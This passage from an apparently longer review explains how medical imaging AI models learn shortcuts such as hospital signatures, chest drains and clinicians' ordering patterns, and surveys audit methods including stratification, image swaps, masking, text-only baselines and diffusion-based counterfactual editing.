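Stratification fails if the disease and the companion feature always occur together. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that several groups doing early research on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. An auditor who splits such data by source gets one stratum with only positive cases and one with only negative cases, so cannot compute an AUC in either. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that the usual techniques for reducing the influence of a companion feature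 also fail when the association is perfect.

DeGrave and colleagues tested COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays from sources not used in training. They trained one set of classifiers on the usual mixture, with positive images largely from figures in scientific papers and negative images from ChestX-ray14. They trained another set on images from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. Both sets of classifiers had an average AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own data. On each other's data, they averaged 0.70 and 0.76, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also remained when positive cases in the Spanish data had to show signs of COVID-19 according to a radiologist, so positive cases with no visible disease are unlikely to be the cause.

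The researchers then edited images to see what the classifiers had learned. In one example, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost even. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect. This is strong evidence that the marker affected the model's output for this pair of images, but it doesn't show how often a marker determines the result.

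A test at a new hospital can miss shortcuts that work at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from hospitals outside their training data. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can score better at both by recognising men. The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore overstate how well the classifiers recognised signs of the disease.

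Better data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated the cases in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

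### Audits of newer models

The classifiers in these four studies are now old, and most were small networks pre-trained on everyday photographs. Many current systems begin with an image encoder, a large network that converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be used for many tasks. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) searched the embeddings of chest X-rays for traces of the patient's sex, age and race. They applied 13 detection methods to seven encoders on CheXpert and four on a second collection. Some of the encoders were built specially for medical images.

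On CheXpert, between six and eight of the 13 methods flagged sex in each encoder. But three of the methods also flagged a shortcut every time in simulated data that contained none. Without those three, the count falls to between three and five out of ten on CheXpert, and it was two or three out of ten on the second collection. The methods also gave identical results for age and race in every encoder, which Cajas and colleagues attribute to yes-or-no thresholds that hide real differences. The traces show that a diagnostic model built on these encoders could use a patient's sex, but showing that a model does so would require comparing its diagnoses.

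*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) compares errors across subgroups for mammography models that classify small patches of the image as normal or abnormal. Breast density, race, age and type of abnormality are related to one another, so the audit adjusts for the others when it examines each one. After this adjustment, architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Density and race had no significant association with missed abnormalities, though density did affect false alarms. The main weakness involved a sign of disease rather than a feature that accompanies it, and an audit that split results only by race or age would not have found it.

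### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, stained with two dyes and often scanned into a computer. Researchers have trained models to predict much more from these slides, including mutations that ordinarily require a laboratory test to detect. Many of these researchers use The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumours from many hospitals. Each hospital preserves, stains and scans tissue in its own way.

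Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital that supplied a slide. Across six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Standard colour-correction methods lowered it, but it remained above 0.85 for every cancer.

Hospitals also differ in their patients, so a model can predict a patient's ancestry or tumour stage partly by recognising the hospital. In threefold cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three parts, train on two and test on the third, and repeat this until each part has been the test set. They usually divide the patients at random, so most hospitals have patients in both the training and the test data, and recognising the hospital can improve the model's test results. Howard and colleagues instead put all of each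 hospital's patients in the same part, using an optimisation method to keep the feature of interest about equally common in all three.

They compared the two divisions for 58 features of patients and tumours. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average when hospitals stayed together. Of the 56 features that the models could predict under the usual division, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer predictable. For ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, but the models remained about as good at distinguishing the two main types of breast cancer, which pathologists can tell apart under a microscope. The AUC generally fell most for features with no well-established visible basis, which fits the explanation that the models had been recognising hospitals.

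Some of the decline may have other causes. Howard and colleagues note that a real biological link would also disappear from the results if it existed at only one hospital, and that scores for rare mutations can change by chance. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt results from data divided at random. In *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers*, Arslan, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) trained 12,093 models on the same collection to predict 4,031 markers, and half of the models had an AUC of at least 0.644. They corrected the colours and kept each patient's data in one part, but they divided the patients at random rather than by hospital, so some of those modest scores could reflect the hospital rather than the tumour.

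### Models that follow a correlated marker

Keeping each hospital's patients together when splitting the data does not help if two features of the tumour are correlated at every hospital. In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), which results from faulty DNA repair. MSI changes how the tissue looks, so a model trained to find BRAF mutations might learn to find MSI instead.

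A stratified test can reveal whether a model that appears to predict BRAF mutations is only detecting microsatellite instability (MSI). In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 150 have MSI. BRAF is mutated in 60 of those 150 and in 40 of the other 850. A model that detects MSI perfectly, and nothing else, flags 60 of the 100 tumours with a BRAF mutation and leaves 810 of the 900 others unflagged. Its sensitivity for BRAF mutation is 60%, its specificity is 90% and its AUC is 0.75. When the auditor tests the tumours with and without MSI separately, the AUC is 0.5 in each group, because the model flags every tumour in the first and none in the second. A model that detected the effect of the BRAF mutation itself would score above 0.5 in both groups.

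Dawood, Branson and colleagues applied this reasoning to several cancers, data sets and types of model in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026). They found strong dependencies between the markers in the training data, and between markers and other features of the disease. The models' accuracy for one marker varied substantially with the status of the others, so the models had not isolated the marker they were meant to detect. Unlike a drain or a scanner, a correlated marker is a real property of the tumour, but a doctor choosing a drug that targets one mutation still needs to know whether the tumour has that mutation.

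Another check is to compare a model with a simple baseline. ICT&Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* reports that the study's models predicted some markers with slightly over 80% accuracy, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, gave about 75%. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* compares slide models with a model given only the patient's age and sex, the organ, and the side of the bowel where the tumour grew. The two kinds of model performed similarly for mutations in two genes, NRAS and PIK3CA. This leaves little evidence that the slide models detected the mutations, though it does not prove that they used those four facts.

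### Records that contain the doctor's suspicion

Hospital records describe what doctors did as well as the patient's condition. A blood test at three in the morning, or a second test an hour after the first, suggests someone was worried. A model trained on such records can learn to detect the doctor's suspicion instead of the illness.

In 2018, Agniel and colleagues compared two ways of predicting death from laboratory tests associated with mortality. One used only the timing of the order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test). The other used the result and whether the laboratory had marked it as abnormal. According to Badgeley and colleagues, the timing predicted death better than the result for 68% of the tests. Images can also carry information about the order. Using hip X-rays alone, Badgeley and colleagues predicted with an AUC of 0.79 whether the doctor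 had marked the order as a priority, about as well as they predicted fracture.

For an alarm that runs throughout a hospital stay, the auditor can recompute the AUC using only the scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected or treated the disease. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target for such alarms. Once a doctor suspects sepsis, staff add blood cultures, antibiotics and fluids to the record. A model that responds to these entries will give high scores to the right patients, but too late to be of much use.

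At the University of Michigan, Kamran and colleagues (2024) audited a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software. The model's AUC was 0.62 when they used scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. Some of those scores came after doctors had begun to test for sepsis or treat it. Excluding those scores lowered the AUC to 0.47, no better than guessing.

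A drop like this may mean that the model was relying on the doctors' actions, or that the illness left too little evidence in the record before anyone noticed it. In the second case, better training might help only if the early record contains some usable trace of the illness. In either case, the earlier AUC is a misleading measure of how much warning the alarm provides.

### Unrecorded features, small groups and severity

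Auditors can split patients only by recorded features. Zech and colleagues' network easily identified images from the emergency department because the scanners there came from a different manufacturer and the archive stored their pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images by hand. Records can also be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening*, which stratifies the results of a program for examining the retina, mentions missing data and impossible numerical values in its records. Matching patients on such entries leaves real differences between the groups.

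Software can sometimes find a group that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung cases by the classifier's internal representation of each image, without giving the software any information about drains. In the cluster with few errors, 84% of cases had a drain, compared with 17% in the cluster with many errors. A radiologist would probably notice the difference between the clusters. The same method did not separate the important groups in a collection of bone X-rays, so failing to find a hidden group is weak evidence that none exists.

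Each additional feature also makes the strata smaller. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, far more than the 207 fractures in the Mount Sinai test set. Even splitting by one feature can leave few cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide hip-fracture model, which had passed the matched audit, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% confidence interval for the 90.0% figure runs from roughly 76% to 96%.

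Severity is harder to control for, because it often differs between the groups that an audit compares. At Mount Sinai, most X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel. Pneumonia in such patients is probably more extensive and easier to see. If a model does better on portable scans, it may be recognising the scanner or the larger patches in the lungs. Stratifying by severity as well would help to separate these explanations, but only if someone has graded severity independently of the model's score. Editing images avoids the comparison between patients, because a tester can erase a collapsed lung and keep the drain, or change the staining of a slide and keep the tumour.

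## Tests made from unedited images of different patients

Evaluators can choose real cases in which a disease and its usual signs don't occur together, such as benign findings that look like cancer and cancers that can't be seen on the image. They can also ask the same question with another patient's image, or with no image.

### Benign lesions that resemble cancer

In *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*, Zouzos, Milovanovic and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial mammography program, Lunit's Insight MMG, on screening images from 10,889 women in Stockholm. The program scores each case from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a case as flagged if it scored above 0.40.

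| Group | Women | Flagged by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy confirmed cancer within a year of the mammogram | 917 | 84% |
| Benign biopsy, never breast cancer | 234 | 11% |
| Neither cancer nor a benign biopsy | 9,738 | 3.5% |

The program flagged women with a benign biopsy about three times as often as other healthy women, but far less often than women with cancer. Some of the mammograms from women with a benign biopsy may not have shown the lesion, because the biopsy could come years before or after the image. The program flagged 16% of the 104 women who had their benign biopsy in the six months after the mammogram.

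The same data show how selection bias can distort a comparison with doctors. Among women whose benign biopsy came after the mammogram, radiologists had recalled 57% and the program flagged 15%. Radiologists' decisions had led to these biopsies, so the group included benign lesions that had worried a radiologist. Women with benign lesions that only the program would have flagged had no biopsy and stayed among the healthy controls. This selection favours the program, so the gap doesn't establish that it is better at recognising benign lesions. If two readers each raise ten false alarms, all on different lesions, and only the first reader's lesions are biopsied, the biopsied group will include ten errors by the first reader and none by the second.

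A study of prostate MRI has a similar problem. *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* covers 138 lesions with a targeted biopsy, of which 56 proved benign. When scores of 3 or more on a five-point scale of suspicion were counted as positive, radiologists had a specificity of 20% and the program 70%. But doctors rarely biopsy a lesion they scored below 3, and only 14 of the 138 had such a score, so the radiologists' specificity was bound to be low. With a cut-off of 4, radiologists had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the program had 81% and 78%. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is then almost the same, at 0.60 for the radiologists and 0.59 for the program.

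Biopsied cases are a harder test than a mixture of cancers and healthy tissue. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, one analysis includes only breasts with a tissue diagnosis, 73 with cancer and 535 with benign lesions. The radiologists' average specificity on these breasts was 69.8%, lower than in the whole study. The AI system's specificity was 8.5 percentage points higher than the radiologists' average.

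With tissue slides, the pathologist can examine everything the program receives, and so can check any false alarm. *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* reports that most false alarms fell on known mimics of cancer or on dense inflammation. Models differ in the direction of their errors. In *DALPHIN* (2026), which compares vision-language models with pathologists, Gemini called 19.6% of benign tumours malignant and 8.9% of malignant ones benign, while the figures for GPT were 10.7% and 33.5%. When pathologists erred, they more often chose an intermediate category, such as "uncertain".

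### Cancers without a visible sign

Doctors need evidence from outside the mammogram to know that an invisible cancer exists. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started from 1,890 biopsy-confirmed breast cancers at a hospital in Seoul. In 128 of these cases, a breast radiologist had found no evidence of cancer on the mammogram. The researchers ran Lunit's program on the 128 cases, and it flagged 49 at a cut-off of 10 out of 100, lower than the 40 used in Stockholm. They compared the program's most suspicious spot with ultrasound and MRI. It matched the tumour's location in 40 cases and was somewhere else in nine, for example on normal glandular tissue or on an image with the wrong brightness setting.

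The study included no healthy women, so it cannot show how many false alarms the low cut-off would cause. The location check partly makes up for this. If the scores were unrelated to the tumours, the spot would be in the wrong breast about half the time. A match in 40 of 49 cases is strong evidence that the images contained something related to the cancer that the radiologist had not recognised.

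The program may be responding to something other than the tumour itself. Of the 40 women whose cancer the program located, 19 had a lump that could be felt, compared with 10 of the other 88. In three of the four cases the paper illustrates, staff had stuck a small marker on the skin over a lump or a swollen lymph node, and such markers show up on the mammogram. In the case with the highest score, the marker was in the same quarter of the breast as the spot the program marked. A skin marker is a companion feature, and a program could learn to respond to it. Markers are unlikely to explain the results for the 21 women without symptoms, whose cancers were found by ultrasound screening.

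Lee, Mustafaev and Nishikawa (2023), in *Impact of GAN artifacts for simulating mammograms on identifying mammographically occult cancer*, included healthy controls. They had mammograms from 97 women with a cancer in one breast that was not visible on the mammogram and 236 women with two consecutive negative screenings, all with dense breasts. A network that compared each woman's left and right breasts separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70, which rose to 0.77 when the network also compared the real breast with a computer-generated healthy version of it. The researchers always generated the right breast for healthy women but generated the breast with the tumour for cancer patients. A generated left breast therefore always indicated cancer, and a network could have used this cue. However, a network that used only the generated comparisons reached an AUC of just 0.68, so it probably made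 little use of it.

Selection affects these cases too, because an invisible cancer enters a study only if a lump, another type of scan or a later screening reveals it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial that uses MRI to search for such cancers. Researchers invited women with a negative mammogram and an AI score in the top 6.9%. The scans can find cancers before they cause symptoms, but only among women with high scores, so the trial cannot measure how many invisible cancers receive low scores.

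### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia and colleagues built their audit of chest X-ray models from 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,400 ask whether a finding is present, and their answers are split nearly evenly between yes and no. Another 452 concern findings that a radiologist has marked with a box, so the answer is always yes. The other 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray, and the sentence contains a deliberate error in 576 of them.

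Five of the eight systems are vision-language models. Two are language models that receive only the question, which shows how well a system can do from the wording alone. The eighth is a set of simple classifiers built on RAD-DINO, an X-ray encoder, and receives only the image.

The same-label and opposite-label swaps apply to the 1,852 questions about findings. The researchers define the opposite-label flip rate as the share of correct answers that change after an opposite-label swap, and the swap specificity premium as the difference between that rate and the corresponding rate for same-label swaps.

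| System | Accuracy on the original questions | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Premium (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
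| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

RAD-DINO's accuracy covers only the questions about findings, and small mismatches in the last column arise because systems left some questions unanswered. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to everything. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the label did. The first four systems used the image, but they left between 40% and 52% of their initially correct answers unchanged when the new X-ray had the opposite label. Each of the eight systems behaved the same way on 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

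A system that kept half of its answers may still have used every X-ray. After an opposite-label swap, an unchanged answer is a wrong answer about the new image, and these systems are often wrong. Gemma was right on 54% of the opposite-label replacements and 78% of the same-label ones, an average of 66%. The four systems' balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) on the original questions was between 62% and 69%. The systems therefore did about as well on the replacements as on the original questions.

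The gap between Gemma's 54% and 78% suggests that a system tends to give the same answer to a given question, whichever X-ray it receives. This tendency varies by finding. The four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). Three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air.

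### The objection that a swap changes the whole patient

A replacement X-ray shows another person, who may have a different build or other diseases, and it may come from a different scanner. Any of these differences might change a system's answer. The same-label swap controls for them because it also replaces the whole patient but keeps the correct answer the same. A system that reacted only to the new patient would change its answers equally often after both swaps, as Mistral did. The other four systems changed their answers 23 to 42 points more often when the swap also changed the correct answer, and this gap must come from something that differs between X-rays with and without the finding.

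That something could still be a companion feature. The program from the earlier example detects only chest drains, yet it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for collapsed lung. The new patient usually matches the old one in having or lacking a drain after a same-label swap, and usually differs after an opposite-label swap. The program's premium would be 80 + 95 − 100 = 75 points, higher than that of any system in the audit, although it has learned nothing about collapsed lungs.

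Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that other findings, devices and features of the scan may accompany the label. They were able to check one of these, the view (the direction of the X-ray beam), which often differs between very sick patients and others. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the four systems' premiums were between 16 and 34 points, so the view cannot explain the whole effect. Drains and other diseases still might. Matching on more features would help, as would comparing images of the same patient, such as colonoscopy frames with and without a polyp.

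### Covering the marked region

The researchers tested whether the systems used the finding itself by covering the radiologist's box with a black rectangle in the 452 X-rays that had one. They defined the causal grounding rate as the share of correct answers that changed when the box was covered. As a control, they covered an area of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest.

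| System | Changed when the box was covered | Changed when another area was covered | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 |

The RAD-DINO classifiers had the highest premium in the swap test, but their output hardly changed when the marked region was removed. They may use companion features, or signs of disease that extend beyond that region. The two tests therefore measure different things, and a system that clearly uses the image may depend little on the region where a radiologist sees the finding.

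The covering test is hard to interpret, even with radiologists' results for comparison. Two radiologists read 100 of the same X-rays with and without the rectangle, and were told to judge from the rest of the image if it hid the region they needed. One changed 38% of their correct answers and the other 13%, so they must still have been able to see much of the evidence. In a sample of 120 boxes, one radiologist judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that only 47 did. Where a finding had several boxes, each test covered only one.

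A system's confidence did not show which answers depended on the marked region. Qwen's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the box was covered and 94% for correct answers that stayed the same. An answer might stay the same because the X-ray contains plenty of other evidence, which would justify the higher confidence, or because the system never relied on the finding.

### Text-only controls and radiologists

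MedGemma-27B-text, which never received an X-ray, scored higher on the full set of questions than two of the vision-language models. On the 452 questions whose answer was always yes, it scored 91.8%, and it beat Gemma by 4.5 points on those that both models answered. It did so well on these because it answered yes to 93% of questions about findings. On the 1,976 questions that cannot be answered without the X-ray, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's.

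The mix of cases affects comparisons with doctors in the same way. On a balanced set of 200 X-rays, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The radiologists saw the images at a higher resolution (512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224), which somewhat favours them. On another 80 X-rays, all with the finding present, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time.

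### Similar images with different answers

A hard negative is a replacement image that closely resembles the original but has a different correct answer. It makes the test more demanding than a random replacement, which may look nothing like the original. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, to select the image with the most similar embedding among those with a different recorded answer.

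Four small models received a replacement image but were scored against the answer for the original, so a model that uses the replacement should lose accuracy. Swapping images lowered accuracy by 48 to 61 points on everyday images but by at most 6.5 points on medical ones, so the models' medical answers hardly depended on which of the two images they received.

The way the images were paired may explain some of this difference. The selection rule compares the recorded answers for two images, but those answers may be to different questions. An X-ray with the answer "no" to a question about a fracture could replace one with the answer "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart, even if both hearts are enlarged. In the pairs the researchers made for training, some similarity scores reached the maximum of 1.00, which suggests that an image was sometimes paired with a copy of itself. A stricter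 version of the test would have an expert answer the original question for both images.

Zafar and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for changing its answer after such a swap. Its accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, but the reward did not make it more sensitive to the image in general. When they cut the images into patches and shuffled them, the model kept its answer in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the original model.

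In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 40 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and replaced each image with a hand-picked one that matched a wrong option, making that option the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely on learned links between images and answers.

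The results also show that both models used the image. A model that ignored it would have kept its original answers, nearly all of which were now wrong, so it would have scored far below 50%. Scores may also have dropped partly because the new images were harder to read, as Gu and colleagues note, or because the case description still fitted the original diagnosis better.

### Rare anatomy

In images of unusual anatomy, what is visible conflicts with what a model would predict from typical anatomy. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of rare variants, such as extra fingers, fused kidneys and a heart on the right side. They matched each with an image of typical anatomy and asked the same simple question about both, for example how many fingers the hand has. Most of these variants are not diseases, so the test measures whether a model reports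 what is visible.

Across 25 vision-language models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on anatomical variants. GPT-5, the best on the variants, fell from 80% to 44%. The wrong answers usually described typical anatomy. The models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of the cases with a single fused kidney, and five fingers in 74% of the cases with more than five.

Three medical students who answered the same questions scored 91% on typical images and 83% on the variants. Their accuracy fell by 8 points, compared with 43 for the models, so the difficulty of recognising the variants explains only a small part of the models' drop. Larger models did not do better. In the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model scored 25.0% on the variants and the largest, with over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 25.9%. Telling models that the anatomy might be unusual raised the accuracy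 of most by 4 to 14 points, which suggests that expectations account for some of the errors but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

### Withholding the image

The simplest test is to ask the question without the image. Gu and colleagues found that this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. A good doctor could answer some of these questions from the short case history that comes with them, so the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing would give 20%.

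Part of that advantage came from the list of options. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20% without the image and rose to 90.9% with it. The model may have learned which answers tend to be correct among familiar alternatives, or it may have seen the published questions in training.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that models often describe images they never received. They asked leading models 200 questions about images without including the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. On six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray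 benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored both the leading vision-language models and radiologists, so outscoring radiologists doesn't prove that a model reads X-rays.

A drop in accuracy also depends on what a model does when it has no usable image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27.9 points, largely because it refused to answer, which is a sensible response to a blank image. Three other models lost between 2.4 and 8.5 points. In the chest X-ray audit, the vision-language models that used the image were also given random noise or a photograph of a cat. They answered "no" to every question about a finding, if they answered at all, so their remaining accuracy depended only on how often "no" was correct.

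Specialist training can improve a model's ability to guess answers without the image more than its ability to read the image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a pathology model, Patho-R1, with the general model it was built from. On one benchmark of tissue images, Patho-R1 scored 11.5 points higher than the general model with the image and 17.3 points higher without it. The training therefore reduced the image's contribution to the score by 5.8 points.

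Researchers can remove the questions that models answer correctly without the image, but this filter introduces a bias of its own. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. On a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the image fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 49% of such questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter also discards many sound questions. The remaining questions are those that all three models got wrong without the image, which helps to explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from chance. The researchers therefore use the filtered scores only to compare the three models.

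Even a perfect version of this test could not show that a model uses the lesion, because leaving out the image removes the lesion, the drain, the scanner's effect on the image and the rest of the patient together. Without the X-ray, the program that detects only drains would fall to chance, and so would a program that recognises collapsed lungs. A small drop in performance is also ambiguous when the text contains enough information for a diagnosis, because a model may use the image when it has one and still diagnose correctly from the text alone.

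## Editing the finding or its companions in X-rays and skin photographs

Withholding or swapping a patient's image changes every feature in it at once. To isolate one feature, a tester needs two images of the same patient that differ only in that feature. If the feature is a mark on the skin, the tester can add it with a pen. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it, so photographs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, may show ink more often than photographs of harmless moles. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. They tested a melanoma classifier that had European approval as a medical device on both sets of photographs, and on a third set with the ink cropped out.

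| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms on the same moles. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which suggests that the ink raised the scores of most lesions without changing their order much. A clinic that uses a fixed cut-off would still get the extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common among the melanomas in the classifier's training images.

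The first two rows are the fair comparison. The model did better on cropped photographs than on photographs that never had ink, so cropping probably helped in some way other than removing ink, for instance by removing the surrounding skin.

Most companion features are harder to add than ink on skin. Doctors would not remove a patient's chest drain or cause a collapsed lung to test a classifier, so testers edit the image instead.

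### How a diffusion model edits an image

Most recent editing tools use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. During training, software mixes each image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a starts near 1 and falls towards 0 over many steps, until almost nothing of the image is left. With a = 0.64, a pixel value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.5 give 0.64 − 0.30 = 0.34. The network receives the noisy image, the step number and a text description, and learns to predict the noise. If it predicts −0.5, the software can calculate the original pixel value, 0.8. To create a new image, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

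Editing an existing X-ray requires a way to keep the patient the same. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, use a method with three stages:

1. Add noise to the original X-ray at every level and save each noisy version.
2. For each step back towards the clean image, calculate and save the correction that takes the network's output exactly to the next saved version.
3. Start again from the noisiest version and apply the same corrections, but with a new text, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a radiologist's usual phrase for a normal chest X-ray.

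The saved corrections play the same role as the patient's noise in Pearl's abduction step, and they help keep the ribs and heart in place. The new text, however, affects the image through whatever associations the network learned in training, rather than through a causal equation.

To strengthen the effect of the text, the software predicts the noise once with the text and once without it, multiplies the difference by a weight, here 15, and adds the result to the prediction made without the text. If the predictions for a pixel are 0.22 with the text and 0.20 without it, the software uses 0.20 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.50. This removes the disease thoroughly, but it would also alter anything else the network associates with the text.

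RadEdit therefore uses two masks, which outline regions of the image. The text has this exaggerated effect only inside the edit mask, which might cover the collapsed lung. Inside the keep mask, which might cover the drain, the software restores the saved version of the original after every step. It also restores the original where the two masks overlap, because it applies the keep mask last. Regions outside both masks can change slightly, without guidance from the text, so that the edited part blends in.

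### Why earlier editors deleted the drain

An earlier tool, LANCE, edits the whole image from a text prompt, without a mask. In an example from Pérez-García and colleagues, LANCE removed a collapsed lung and also removed the chest drain. The diffusion model had learned from hospital X-rays, in which drains and collapsed lungs tend to appear together, so a description of a normal chest also implied no drain.

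Another tool, DiffEdit, selects the region to edit automatically, based on the text prompt. The researchers kept the mention of the drain in the prompt and changed only the description of the collapse, to "No pneumothorax". The selected region often included the drain and missed parts of the collapse. Its Dice score, a measure of overlap that is 100 for identical outlines and 0 for separate ones, was 18 against the expert outline. Even with settings tuned to each image, the score was only 34.

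An X-ray edited to remove both the collapse and the drain may accurately represent an intervention on the disease, which would remove both. But it can't reveal a shortcut, because a classifier that changes its answer to "absent" might have responded to the missing collapse or to the missing drain.

### Removing the disease and keeping its companions

Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays and used it to test classifiers that they expected to rely on shortcuts. For comparison, they ran each test on a second classifier whose training did less to encourage shortcuts.

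The COVID-19 test follows the audit by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee. One classifier learned from positive X-rays from the Valencia region and negative X-rays from a hospital in Boston. The comparison classifier learned from positive and negative cases, all from Valencia. The researchers replaced the visible signs of COVID-19 in Valencian X-rays with normal-looking lung and left everything outside the marked boxes unchanged, including the left/right markers.

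The second test used X-rays from the CANDID-PTX collection, edited to remove the collapsed lung but keep the drain. One classifier was trained on that collection, where drains rarely appear without a collapsed lung. The comparison classifier was trained on another collection to outline the collapse as well as detect it.

| Edit | Classifier | Accuracy on real images | "Absent" on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
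| COVID-19 signs removed, hospital's look kept (2,774 images) | Positives and negatives from different hospitals | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | Positives and negatives both from Valencia | 74.4% | 76.0% |
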